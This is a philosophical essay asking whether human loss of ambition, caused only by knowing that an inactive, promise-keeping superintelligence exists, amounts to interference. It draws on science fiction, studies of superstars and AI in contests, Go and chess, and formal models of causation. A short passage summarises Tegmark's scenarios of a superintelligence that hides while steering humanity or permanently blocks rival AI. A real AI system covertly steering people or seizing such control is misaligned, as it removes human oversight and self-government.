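# Whether Morale Harms Caused Only by Human Awareness of an Inactive Superintelligence Count as Interference

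## The question and a worked example

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Writers have proposed various ways for people to live beside one. One of the gentlest is separation, in which humans keep a territory and govern it themselves, and the superintelligence promises to stay out.

A promise like that plainly rules out conquest and manipulation. It is less clear what the promise does for people who lose heart simply because they know the superintelligence exists. A young chemist may decide against spending twenty years on a problem that the superintelligence could solve in an afternoon. Suppose many people make similar choices, and the region ends up with less science and less confidence in its own decisions. Has the superintelligence interfered, even though it did nothing there?

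### An invented case

This example and its numbers are fictional. In a region that humans govern, 200 of every 1,000 university graduates used to begin careers in research. Then people built a superintelligence, S, which promised to stay out of the region and has fully kept its promise. Everyone in the region knows that S exists, because its construction and promise were public. Five years later, 140 of every 1,000 graduates begin careers in research.

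The fall is 60 per 1,000, or 30 percent of the earlier figure. Career counts are only a rough sign of people's state of mind. Some of the missing 60 may have lost their ambition. Others may have realized that they wanted research mainly for the prestige and now be happier building furniture, so they weren't harmed. The two figures also don't show what else changed in the region during those five years.

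### What "inactive" rules out

S is inactive in a strict sense. It is still running and able to act, but it sends nothing into the region, answers nothing from it and changes nothing there. The promise was its last communication. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that an unused power can itself dominate people, but whether he is right is a separate issue.

This excludes advice and messages from S, which would do most of the damage on the account of George Wald, a biologist and Nobel laureate. At a 1972 symposium in Boston, transcribed in *Life Beyond Earth & the Mind of Man* (ed. Berendzen, 1973), Wald said that the mere thought of more advanced technologies elsewhere in the galaxy was "a little terrifying" to him, but he could imagine no worse nightmare than communicating with one. People had worked hard for their understanding of nature, he said, and he would be proud of a human cure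 for cancer. Receiving the cure by radio would instead leave humanity attached to the senders "as by an umbilical cord".

Two other speakers thought that Wald worried too much. The physicist Philip Morrison expected that any message would take generations to interpret, and that scientists would still have to test whether its contents were right. The theologian Krister Stendahl addressed Wald's fear of the bare awareness of superior minds, which is the part that does apply to S. He did not find that awareness threatening at all. He said it would be an achievement for people to know their importance without resting it on "illusions of uniqueness".

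The example also rules out covert steering. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises two futures from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* that resemble the example but don't match it. Tegmark's "Protector God" intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of controlling their own destiny, and hides so well that many doubt it exists, whereas S does nothing and everyone knows about it. His "Gatekeeper" interferes only as much as it must to stop anyone from building another superintelligence, but this permanently holds back technological progress. A researcher who gives up under a Gatekeeper has therefore met a real barrier, which S does not impose.

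Finally, S does not compete economically. It neither buys nor sells anything in the region, and outside traders do not bring in its inventions. If a laboratory closed because S did the same work for less, its staff would have a familiar grievance, which we could explain without the idea of lost morale.

### Morale harm and its neighbours

Morale harm means a lasting fall in ambition, effort or trust in one's own judgment. An awareness-only effect reaches people only because they know or believe that the superior mind exists. A convincing hoax about S could produce such an effect, but S itself could not if its existence were secret.

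Suppose four of the missing graduates explain themselves. The first says she no longer trusts her own ideas and cannot see why she should work them out when S could do it better. The second is afraid S will break its promise and sees no use in long training. The third thinks people had no right to build S, and she has left science in protest. The fourth wanted a research post, but the foundation that would have paid for it closed its programme.

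Only the first graduate describes morale harm. The frightened graduate needs good evidence that S will keep its word, which wouldn't help the first, who never doubted that it would. Better pay or a new grant would bring the fourth back to the laboratory. The protester wants an argument about the decision to build S, or perhaps an apology for it, and her complaint is at least as much against the builders as against S.

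In practice these reasons mix. S does not trade with the region, so any loss of income must result from what people there do. For example, a foundation whose directors have lost heart may cancel its grants, and the people paid from those grants then lose their salaries.

People can also be discouraged when nobody is poorer. In a short story for the journal *Nature*, Chiang (2000) imagined human scientists who realise that they will probably never make an original contribution again, because enhanced "metahumans" have gone so far beyond them. Some leave science. Others turn to deciphering metahuman publications, or take metahuman devices apart to learn the physics behind them rather than to make rival products. A later passage, which the blog post *The Evolution of Human Science* (2014) reproduces, describes an economy of abundance with no evidence of competition between humans and metahumans.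 Chiang's metahumans are far from inactive, since they publish and people use their devices, but his scientists' discouragement does not come from lost wages.

### Where the worry comes from

The best-known early version is Arthur C. Clarke's 1953 novel *Childhood's End*. Powerful aliens, the Overlords, take control of the Earth through the United Nations and bring peace and prosperity. Science then declines. Hank Greely, a law professor who reread the novel for Stanford Law School's *BioSci Fi* (2013), quotes Clarke's explanation that it "seemed futile" to spend a lifetime on secrets that the Overlords had probably uncovered long before. As "probably" indicates, people in the novel give up because of a guess about what the Overlords know. The essay *Childhood's End* (2016) gives a longer extract, in which curiosity and leisure survive and there are plenty of technologists, but few people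 do original work.

Clarke's world is a poor match for the region in other respects, because the Overlords rule it and have changed nearly everything about daily life. Clarke attributes the decline of creative art to the end of conflict, which the Overlords brought about. Only the decline of science looks like an effect of awareness alone, and even that is an outcome Clarke chose for his story.

Seven years after the novel, the Brookings Institution raised a similar possibility in a report for NASA, *Proposed Studies on the Implications of Peaceful Space Activities for Human Affairs*. Michael, Baranson and colleagues (1960) wrote that "scientists and engineers might be the most devastated" by the discovery of relatively superior creatures. They reasoned that these professions, more than others, stand for the mastery of nature, and that a more advanced understanding of nature might overturn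 all human theories.

The sentence is more tentative in context. It appears in an endnote and opens with "It has been speculated", with no indication of who speculated. It concerns discovery, which makes it more relevant to S than a warning about contact would be. According to the same note, sufficiently superior creatures might choose to have little or no contact with humans. The evidence was thin. Michael and colleagues reported that when readers of the *Saturday Review* were asked about superior life, most skipped the question, though they had answered many other speculative questions in detail.

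The main text of the report was calmer. The Brookings Institution's *Communications, Technology, and Extraterrestrial Life*, a later retrospective on the report, quotes the view that the existence of such beings might become "simply one of the facts of life". Clarke was also calm in his nonfiction. In an article on extraterrestrials, Clarke (1968) called the case he thought most likely "Discovery Without Contact", meaning that people obtain proof that other intelligent beings exist or once existed. The book *Xenology* quotes his forecast that after the first excitement the world would carry on "much as before", because the ordinary person would conclude that it all happened long ago and had nothing to do with him.

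This is a fair objection to the worry, and for most people it may well be right. But both reassurances depend on distance. The Brookings report discussed signals with an enormous time lag, and Clarke's ordinary person is unconcerned because the aliens are remote in time. S is nearby, is already running, and could act tomorrow. Finding out whether knowing about S lowers ambition would take evidence that neither a novel nor an endnote can supply.

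### Yudkowsky's case against the Minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who writes about the risks of advanced AI, stated the worry most sharply in his essay *Amputation of Destiny*, which criticises the Culture, the interstellar society in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels. The Culture's people are healthy, free and rich, and usually live for about four hundred years. Superintelligent machines called Minds run their ships and population centres. Banks wrote that the one desire the Culture could not satisfy from within was the urge not to feel useless, and that its people justified their easy lives by doing good works among less advanced civilisations.

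Yudkowsky compares the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories. Four children are supposed to be the heroes of the war against the White Witch, but Aslan musters the army and defeats her, and he never needed their help. Yudkowsky then imagines a fan of the novels defending the Culture. The fan concedes that the Minds use people as pawns but says a better-organised society would have laws against that, so "the problem with the Culture is the meddling, not the Minds". S's promise removes the meddling the fan objects to while leaving the mind in place.

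That is not enough for Yudkowsky. He asks readers to picture the same technology, wealth, health and freedom without any Minds to take over the role of main character, and expects many would prefer it. The Minds do not need the humans, he writes, "and yet the humans need to be needed". He would either keep superintelligences "off the local playing field" or design human-level minds with a different emotional makeup.

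The fan objects that only someone with a small and mean soul could not bear the thought of anyone being better, and that talk of souls shrivelling from a loss of meaning is propaganda from opponents of technology. Yudkowsky replies that an argument does not become false because fools also use it. He says he does not want to hold intelligence back, and would like people to grow into Minds themselves at a pace that is good for them. When the fan protests that nobody could remove the Minds and keep the wealth they make possible, he answers that the Minds must then be a necessary evil. In the invented case, the region does not get even that benefit, because it gets nothing from S. The fan also complains that Yudkowsky cares too much about the six billion people who happen to be alive. He replies that he does care about them, and that a good future should not begin by stepping on them.

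Yudkowsky's answer about small souls bears most directly on S. He already believes that the universe contains vast numbers of minds far greater than his own, and he says that any soul liable to shrivel at this can go ahead and shrivel. Merely knowing about superior minds does not trouble him, but having them close by does, on the same field, where they could do anything that people do and do it better. It is unclear whether this concern covers S. S stays out of the region and takes nobody's role, which seems to keep it off the field. But Yudkowsky also asks whether readers would want superintelligences "created in your vicinity", and S is certainly in the vicinity.

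Yudkowsky's argument also does not establish the complaint against S, because it is about what people should create and bases that choice on human preferences. A strong preference for a world without S is a reason not to build it, but it does not follow that S, once built, wrongs anybody by existing.

### What the charge of interference requires

Interference is an intrusion into another's protected domain that can be attributed to the intruder. It can be justified. Police officers who search a house on a valid warrant, for example, interfere with its owner but may be right to do so. People in the region who say that S interfered with them are therefore making several claims, and some could be true while others are false.

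They are claiming, first, that S caused the loss. To support this, they need some view of how many graduates would have gone into research if S had never existed, which may not be the old figure of 200. They also need a view on whether the cause is S itself or what people believe about S.

Responsibility requires more than causation. If a brilliant pianist moves to a small town and an amateur there stops playing, her arrival is part of the reason, but few people would hold her responsible. The amateur drew his own conclusion from her talent, just as the graduates drew theirs from S's abilities.

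Another question is whether S did the harm or only allowed it. Perhaps S could restore the region's morale with one well-chosen message but sends none because it promised not to. On many moral views, failing to prevent a loss is less serious than causing it, but applying that distinction here requires deciding whether a mind does harm or allows it when it merely continues to exist where people know about it.

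Finally, the promise itself can be read narrowly or widely. On the narrow reading, S promises to do nothing in the region, and it keeps that promise by staying inactive. On the wide reading, S promises that life in the region will go on as if S did not exist. Staying inactive is not enough to keep that promise, because people already know about S. It would have to make them forget or coax them back into their laboratories, and the narrow promise forbids both kinds of meddling.

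## How knowing about a superior mind can change ambition and self-trust

The complaint against S holds only if knowing about a superior mind can, by itself, lower ambition or self-trust. Researchers have studied several similar situations, such as golfers facing a champion, scientists in a famous colleague's field, and students whose homework a chatbot could finish. In nearly all of them, though, the superior party competes, helps or publishes. S does none of these, so some of the effects may not carry over.

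Expectancy-value theory, from psychology, helps to sort the evidence. It holds that people's effort depends on whether they expect to succeed and how much they value the task. Tran, Harper and Price (2026), in *Why Put in This Much Effort?*, use a version that divides value into four parts. Intrinsic value is enjoyment of the task, attainment value is its importance to a person's identity, and utility value is its usefulness for other goals, such as a career. Cost is what the person suffers or gives up by doing it, which counts against the other three. A chemist might expect to succeed, love the laboratory and think of herself as a scientist, and still leave because the work would take up every evening for twenty years.

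In this version, the parts change with people's circumstances, including the alternatives open to them. News of S could therefore lower one part without changing the others.

### Lower expected success

People who expect to lose may not try very hard. Economists have an exact version of this idea, which Babington, Goerg and Kitchens (2017), in *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?*, set out before testing it. Several players spend effort to win a single prize, R. Player i has ability θᵢ, spends effort xᵢ and can expect a profit of

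R × θᵢxᵢ / (θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ) − xᵢ

The fraction is the player's chance of winning. If two equally able players compete for 100 dollars, the formula implies that each will spend effort worth 25 dollars. If one is nine times as able, each will spend only 9 dollars' worth, because the weaker player's effort would probably be wasted and the stronger player can win with little effort. With more players, a rival has to be far ahead before the others cut back. A second prize also helps keep effort up, since the weaker players can compete for it.

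S has no effect in this model. It puts nothing into competing for the region's prizes, so its term in the sum is zero however great its ability. A graduate applying for a research post has the same rivals as before and the same chance of getting it.

The exception is someone whose goal is to be the best mind anywhere, or the first to understand something. S's existence puts the first goal out of reach, and nobody can be sure of achieving the second, because S may already have worked out the answer without telling anyone. The scientists in *Childhood's End* give up for this kind of reason. So knowing about S can still weaken ambition, but only in people who define success this way.

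The evidence from real contests is weaker than the theory. *Quitters Never Win* (Brown, 2011) compared professional golfers' scores in tournaments with and without Tiger Woods. When he played, the others scored about 0.2 strokes worse in the first round and 0.8 worse over the whole tournament. Brown found no evidence that media attention or riskier play explained the difference.

According to Babington and colleagues, however, Connolly and Rendleman found no such effect after they corrected Brown's design by changing the sample, adding missing tournaments and allowing for unobserved conditions that affect everyone in a tournament at once. Other researchers found that golfers whom the tour's nearly random pairings put beside Woods played no worse either. Babington and colleagues also ran their own tests on men's and women's golf and men's and women's alpine skiing, each of which had a dominant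 star. They found little robust evidence of discouragement, and weak signs that lower-ranked women skiers did better against the star. Golf therefore gives the complaint against S little support. Even if Brown was right, Woods was competing with the other golfers for the same prize money, whereas S is inactive.

*Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation* (Ferraz and Houf, 2026) reports a more recent experiment in which 1,395 people played 30 rounds of an auction where both bidders pay what they bid but only the higher bidder wins the prize. Some faced another person and some faced one of two AI programs. Separately, the researchers varied the description of the opponent that people read, and every description was true.

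When people read that their opponent was or might be an AI "trained to play optimally", the median closing price fell by 8.8 percent of the prize's value. This estimate holds the actual opponent fixed, so it measures only the effect of the description. The label "an AI" alone had no detectable effect, which suggests that people cared about how well the machine would play, not just that it was a machine.

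That is good evidence that a few words about a machine's ability can change how people behave, but poor evidence of discouragement. Bidders in this auction often pay more than the prize is worth, so holding back can be sensible. People who had read about the optimal player also held back mostly by raising their own bids less often when they were already ahead. If they had been giving up, they would have answered the other player's bids less often when they were behind, but they answered about as often as before.

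### Effort that a machine could have saved

A task can also feel like more of a burden when something else could do it faster. Tran and colleagues interviewed 13 engineering students near the end of an introductory programming course in autumn 2025. Their study is especially relevant because they distinguished the effects of using AI from the effects of knowing what it can do.

Six students said that knowing AI could finish the work made their own effort feel less worthwhile. One, who found coding exciting, said it was "kind of demoralizing" that an AI could do in about three seconds what took her so long. Another called it "really demotivating". A third saw less point in spending hours on a bug that an AI could find at once.

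These are some of the most direct reports of an awareness effect, but Tran and colleagues acknowledge that 13 volunteers from one course cannot show how common it is. The students described their own feelings, and nobody measured their effort. The interviewer also showed them a video, about a minute long, of an AI writing code before asking whether AI had changed each part of their motivation. This may have prompted worries that the students would not have raised themselves. Ten of the 13 also used outside tools such as ChatGPT for their programming, so most were using AI as well as knowing about it.

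The students also differ from the people in the region in that they could have handed the work over. They could have saved an hour of debugging by typing a request, but S answers no requests. If the chemist does not solve her problem, the region may never have the solution, and her twenty years of work are worth as much to it as they were before S existed.

Psychologists describe the lasting emotional pull of an option a person has given up as one kind of cost, and people might still feel a similar pull towards an option they never had. A hiker may enjoy a climb less after learning that a helicopter could reach the summit in two minutes, even if it takes no passengers. It is unclear how strong this feeling would be, or how long it would last, once people were sure that S would never help.

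Much of the recent worry about AI and motivation concerns people who have used it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) includes a reading comprehension experiment with 168 people. Those who had worked with an AI and then lost access to it solved 76 percent of the final problems on average, compared with 89 percent for people who had never had it. They also skipped more problems. For *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), Milton, Ajmani and colleagues collected written accounts from 290 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 25. Many linked dependence on chatbots to fading abilities and lost confidence. These are serious findings about self-trust, but they do not transfer to S, because nobody in the region can become dependent on something that never replies.

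### The value of a skill

People also work hard at a skill because it will be useful later. Six of the students Tran and colleagues interviewed wondered whether programming was losing its value. Seven still thought it essential, and some argued that AI had made understanding programming more important. Students in one course therefore drew opposite conclusions from the same information about AI.

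Jobs are a large part of this concern. *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey of 28 students, who rated their AI-related stress about future careers at an average of 4.54 on a seven-point scale, slightly above the midpoint. This worry has no basis in the region, since S does not compete for work.

Learning about AI can also attract people to technical work. *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (2026) found that more pupils expressed interest in careers in AI, computer science and engineering after workshops about AI than before them. The workshops may have raised interest partly because they were fun, as many pupils singled out the games and interactive parts. They also showed pupils a technology they might one day work on, whereas S is closed to everyone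 in the region.

Utility value should therefore remain largely intact. A medicine that chemists in the region discover will cure people there, and S will not supply one instead. A skill could still lose value if people admired it less. For example, a research career would bring less respect if parents and employers decided that human research was pointless.

### Pride and comparison with someone far better

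Comparison is the route that depends least on anything S does. People can feel small beside a better mind just from knowing that it is better.

In the closest experiment, reported in *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had amateurs and creative professionals design simple computer games with the help of an AI coding agent. A randomly chosen two-thirds of the designers also watched an AI design a game without human input. Before seeing its work, the amateurs expected their own games to fetch 9 cents more than the AI's, and the professionals expected 17 cents more. Both groups were wrong. In the amateurs' market, for example, buyers would pay an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human ones. The designers changed their predictions as soon as they read the AI's idea, before they played its game.

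Afterwards, their pride in their own games fell by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move a designer from the 50th percentile to about the 44th. They would also pay slightly less to put their games on a public website. But their enjoyment of the work and the amount they would pay to do it did not change significantly. Their later games were more creative and more polished than they would otherwise have been.

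In this experiment, people who learned that a machine was better at their task lost a little pride but kept working well. The fall in pride was only just statistically significant, and Conlon and Schwardmann measured it within a session of about an hour, which is too short to show the lasting effect that morale harm requires. The AI was also active. It showed the designers ideas they could learn from, which probably helped their work, and its games went on sale in the same market as theirs, which may have hurt their pride. The experiment therefore doesn't show what knowledge alone would have done.

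*The New Social Image* (Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian, 2026) found a broader loss. The study showed 50 people videos of a team meeting with an AI, varying the AI's competence and initiative. When the AI was highly competent, people generally felt less ownership of the work and found the job less meaningful. This suggests that a colleague's ability can hurt even when it benefits the team. However, the participants were judging an imagined job, and the AI was sharing the team's work. A person can reasonably feel less ownership of a report that someone else partly wrote, but nobody in the region has to share anything with S.

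Comparison can also affect people's trust in their abilities. In *Do AI tutors empower or enslave learners?*, Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2025) quote a student from earlier research as saying, "I will never be better than AI". They also cite evidence that students who better understand what AI can and cannot do are more confident in their academic ability. They recommend teaching students how AI works, which seems sensible for today's chatbots. This might help people who compare themselves with S less, because part of the comfort may come from learning about AI's weaknesses, and S has few that would matter to a discouraged chemist.

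People who work for other reasons may be less at risk. None of the 13 students in the programming course told Tran and colleagues that AI had changed their values or their sense of who they were, and several drew on those values to keep working independently. One saw nothing wrong with AI doing the coding but said, "I want to code too!" A graduate with that attitude loses little by learning about S. The graduate most at risk is one who wanted to be a scientist because scientists were the cleverest people around.

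### Scientists in a star's field

The largest body of evidence about the presence of a superior mind comes from science. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compares the small fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, while still active in research, with similar fields whose stars were still alive.

After a star scientist died, papers by scientists who had never worked with the star rose by 8.6 percent, while papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7 percent. The extra papers were especially likely to be highly cited and came mostly from people new to the field. Living stars seem to have been keeping able outsiders away.

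Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars personally kept outsiders away by blocking grants and publications. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that review grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health, and another three edited journals. Outsiders' papers also rose more after the deaths of more eminent stars, by about 13 percent in the fields of stars with above-median citations and about 4 percent in the others. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the "mere presence" of a pre-eminent scholar seems to be enough to keep outsiders away.

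If that is right, it is the strongest evidence here that a superior mind can discourage people without acting against them. But Azoulay and colleagues caution that their evidence about the reasons is only correlational. Although a star's death is close to a natural experiment, fields with very eminent stars may differ from other fields in many other ways.

The stars' collaborators also seem to have done some gatekeeping. In the fields of the most eminent stars, outsiders' papers rose by about 14 percent where few or none of the star's collaborators had sat on grant panels, but there was no detectable rise where more of them had. The pattern was similar when collaborators held a large share of the field's funding, although not all of these differences were statistically clear. Outsiders who stayed away may therefore have had good reason to expect that a star's collaborators would review their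 grant applications.

Direct gatekeeping by the stars explains very little of the result, but gatekeeping by their circle may explain much more. The rest could come from the discouragement of working beside someone brilliant, or from a practical response to a rival who was still publishing, training students and winning grants. Unlike S, a living star may solve an outsider's problem first and get the credit.

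When the outsiders entered a dead star's field, they wrote fewer papers elsewhere, and their total output did not increase. The stars had affected which problems they worked on, but there was no sign that the stars had affected how much science they did. This could be reassuring about S, since it suggests that people can avoid a superior rival without losing their ambition. It could also be worrying, because a biologist can avoid a star by choosing another problem, but S is better than people at all of them.

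Scientists who had worked with a star published less in the field after the star died, perhaps because the star had been helping them. A human star can therefore discourage some people and support others. S offers no support, so it would do nothing to offset any discouragement its existence causes.

### Go and chess after the machines won

Board game players have known for years that machines can play better than they do. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Strong open-source Go programs followed in October 2017. For the 19 months in between, professionals knew that a far better player existed and could study games it had played, but they had no such program of their own to consult.

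In *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2020) analysed 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals made between 2014 and 2020. For each move, they calculated how much lower the player's chance of winning was than after the move a superhuman program preferred. The quality of play changed little in the 19 months before players could use open-source programs to see how an AI evaluated different moves, and improved only after that.

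This is a fairly close match to knowing about a superior mind without getting its help, and there was no collapse. Go players in the Korean army were in a similar position because they had no access to the open-source programs. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) reports that they did not improve significantly, while players with access did. Their lack of progress is not by itself a sign of discouragement, because they also had no powerful program to learn from.

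Players who had access to superhuman AI became better at thinking for themselves. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) shows gains in the opening and also between the 21st and 50th moves. By then, players have usually never seen the position before, so they can't repeat a memorised answer.

The machines' lead did not end interest in Go either. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero, a later version, a rating of 5,185 and notes that no human has passed 3,900. Under the usual rating formula, a human rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it. Yet the paper calls superhuman programs a boon to Go, because Lee's defeat made the game better known and the programs became excellent tutors.

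Chess has a longer record. A computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and within a few years the best players could not match programs running on ordinary computers. Bilalić and colleagues found that elite players' decisions mostly improved steadily over four decades. Young players did not lose their ambition. The record for the youngest grandmaster, the highest title in chess, fell from 15 years and 4 months in 1991 to 12 years and 7 months by 2002. Magnus Carlsen, the world's top player, has called the program AlphaZero his "hero".

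These are counterexamples to the idea that people give up once something is far better than they are. S would not teach anyone, though, so the later gains in Go and the improvement in chess are weak evidence about its effects. The 19 months after AlphaGo's victory are more relevant, but the data from that period cover only people who were still playing, so they would leave out any professional who despaired and retired. Those who kept playing could also have played well while caring less.

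Games may also be easier to protect than research. A chess player wants to beat other people, and tournaments can keep machines out. A scientist often wants to discover something that nobody knew, and may feel that the achievement is smaller if S knew it first. How many scientists feel this way is an open question that evidence from Go players cannot settle.

Some players did lose faith in what humans knew. In 2017 Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked Go player, lost 3–0 to a version of AlphaGo. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes him as saying that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". Whether or not his loss of confidence was reasonable, Ke Jie had specific grounds for it, because the program had beaten him with moves he could examine. People in the region have never seen S's physics or chemistry. They may suspect that their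 theories are wrong, but S has given them no evidence about which ones, so they have less reason than Ke Jie to distrust any particular judgment.

### What a direct test would need

None of these studies isolates the effect of knowing about an inactive mind. The students could use AI, the game designers saw its work, the auction players bid against it, and the scientists had a living rival. The Go professionals came closest, but they could study AlphaGo's games, and nobody measured their ambition.

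A better experiment would give people difficult, open-ended problems to work on for several months. Everyone would receive the same pay and compete only with other people. One group would learn, truthfully, about an AI system that solves such problems far better than any human but is locked away. The system would never compete with them or answer them, and the researchers would never release its solutions. A second group would hear nothing about the system. Any difference between these two groups would be an awareness-only effect. Two more groups could learn about the same system, with one using it and the other competing against it, to show how much of the usual discouragement comes from getting the system's help or competing with it.

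The researchers would need to record hours worked, the difficulty of the problems people chose, and who dropped out and why. To measure self-trust, they could check how often people abandoned a correct answer because they doubted it. They would also have to ask whether people believed the system would stay locked, since someone who expects it to compete with them later is responding to a different threat. A follow-up a year later would show whether any loss of ambition or self-trust had lasted.

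If the true effect were as small as the 0.14 standard deviations by which the game designers' pride fell, the experiment would need about 800 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Finding a good comparison group would be harder than recruiting that many people, because nearly everyone has now heard of powerful AI. The researchers could use an unfamiliar kind of puzzle, so that participants would not already know how well AI could solve it.

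Testing people individually would also miss how discouragement might spread. In the region, a student may lose heart because her teacher has. To capture that, the researchers would have to assign whole schools or laboratories to each group. Even that experiment would be a mild version of the case, because learning that a locked program is good at puzzles is much less unsettling than learning that S is better at nearly everything.

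## Whether the superintelligence's existence is the cause

Suppose better evidence showed that all 60 missing researchers per 1,000 graduates suffered morale harm because they knew about S, and that the number of researchers per 1,000 graduates would have stayed at 200 if nobody had built S. People could still disagree about the cause. One graduate might say it was the existence of S, another the builders' announcement of it, and a third her classmates' belief that a scientist is worthless if anyone or anything is cleverer.

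### The but-for test

A but-for cause is something without which the outcome would not have happened. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern calls this the standard legal test in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), his paper on how to improve it. The superintelligence's existence passes easily, since without it there would have been nothing to lose heart over, but other things pass too.

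A structural causal model makes this easier to check. It is a list of variables, with equations for how each depends on the others. Five variables are enough here, and each equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false:

- E: S exists.
- A: the builders make S and its promise public.
- K: people in the region know about S.
- B: people measure their worth by being the best.
- F: ambition falls.

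The equations are

A = E

K = A

F = min(K, B)

The builders publish what they build, and people believe them. Ambition falls (F) only if people both know about S (K) and measure their worth by being the best (B), because F is the smaller of K and B. E and B are set outside the model. In the invented case, all five variables equal 1.

To test a counterfactual, we set one variable to a new value and recalculate whatever depends on it. If S did not exist (E = 0), there would be no announcement (A = 0), no knowledge of S (K = 0) and no loss of morale (F = 0). If S existed but was never announced (E = 1, A = 0), nobody would know about it or lose heart. If people did not hold their standard of worth (B = 0), everyone would know about S and nobody would mind. S's existence, the announcement, people's knowledge and their standard of worth are therefore all but-for causes of the same loss, so the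 but-for test cannot single out S.

The model crudely treats the region as one person. We could instead give each of the 200 would-be researchers her own value of B, with B = 1 for the 60 who gave up and B = 0 for the 140 who did not.

When E is 0 and A is 1, the model describes a hoax, and ambition falls just as far. S's existence matters only because it led to the announcement. Experiments show that belief in an AI can have effects even when there is no AI. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), a false AI label made people expect to perform better, but they did not perform better.

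*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports that the mere presence of an AI prediction could lead people to give up a guaranteed reward, and attributes such influence to the prediction's "existence alone". That phrase is a little imprecise, since a prediction nobody had heard of would not have changed anyone's choice, and predictions from a human expert had a stronger effect than the AI's.

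### The Halpern-Pearl definition

The but-for test gives the wrong answer when there is a backup cause. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits it first. The bottle would have broken without her throw, because Billy's rock was on its way, yet Suzy plainly broke it.

The loss of morale could also have a backup cause. Suppose a rival laboratory was about to finish its own superintelligence, T, but dropped the project when S appeared. Without S, the laboratory would have announced T, and the same graduates would have become discouraged. S's existence would then not be a but-for cause of the loss, even though the graduates all compare themselves with S and T was never built.

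Halpern and Judea Pearl, also a computer scientist, developed a definition of actual cause that handles such cases. In Halpern's simplified version, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ, in a model M with outside circumstances u, if three conditions hold:

AC1. (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ

AC2. For some other value x′ of X, and some set of variables W whose actual values are w, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ

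AC3. No smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

The symbol ⊨ means that what follows is true in the model, an arrow means overwriting a variable, and ¬ means "not". AC1 requires that the cause and the outcome both happened. AC2 requires that the outcome would not have happened if the cause had been different and certain other things, possibly none, had stayed as they actually were. AC3 excludes unnecessary parts from the cause, so if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, we should not say that dropping it and sneezing did.

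Without the rival laboratory, E = 1 meets all three conditions. First, S exists and ambition fell. Second, setting E to 0 prevents the fall, even with no other variable frozen. Third, E is a single variable, so it has no smaller part to test. The same steps work for A, K and B. Halpern proves that every but-for cause is an actual cause under all three versions of the definition, so in the basic case the definition cannot separate S's existence from the other causes either.

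AC2 does help with the rival. Let R equal 1 if the laboratory announces T, so that R = 1 − E, and let K = max(A, R), so that K = 1 now means people know about some superintelligence. Setting E to 0 makes R equal 1, and ambition falls anyway. But R was actually 0, and AC2 lets us hold it there. With E and R both at 0, nobody knows about any superintelligence and ambition does not fall. S's existence is therefore an actual cause, even though somebody else would have built a superintelligence and the figure would have been 140 either way.

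Experts still disagree about how to define causation. *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (2026) compares seven definitions that the philosophers Andreas and Günther have proposed, and argues that a few crucial examples undermine them all. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) offers another definition, which also covers processes that involve chance. That would suit the region, since nobody can predict exactly which graduates will give up.

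However, a better definition may not settle the argument about S. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, describe a neighbour who fails to water a holidaymaker's flowers in hot, dry weather. The flowers die, but would have lived if she had watered them or if it had rained. Some philosophers count only the weather as a cause, but a theory based purely on what would have happened otherwise cannot favour the weather over the neighbour, because the outcome depends on both in the same way. Such a theory also cannot favour S over the standard by which people judge themselves as the cause of the harm to morale.

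### Why people would still point to S

Most people would say S caused the fall. They would treat the human wish to be the best as a background condition, much as they say a spark caused a fire and don't mention the oxygen.

Many philosophers have thought it unimportant which condition we single out as the cause. John Stuart Mill held that the real cause is the whole set of conditions, and that we have no right to give the name to just one of them. Bebb and Beebee, in *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, describe the "egalitarian" view, on which everything an effect depends on is equally a cause of it. An egalitarian would accept that S caused the loss and say that human pride caused it too.

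But the choices do follow a pattern. *Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) discusses a story about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them, but professors are not. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left for an urgent message. People rated their agreement that each person had caused the problem on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.2 for the professor and 2.8 for the assistant, although the problem depended equally on both.

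Hitchcock and Knobe propose that people look for something abnormal and imagine something more normal in its place. If the more normal thing would have prevented the outcome, people call the abnormal thing the cause. "Abnormal" combines being unusual with breaking a rule, and abnormality can affect people's judgment even when they blame no one.

S is extremely unusual, and everyone remembers the region without it, while a region where nobody minds being outdone is harder to imagine. But unlike the professor, S has broken no rule. And people who think nobody ought to need to be the best, as Stendahl seemed to, may find the graduates' standard of worth abnormal in the sense that it violates a norm.

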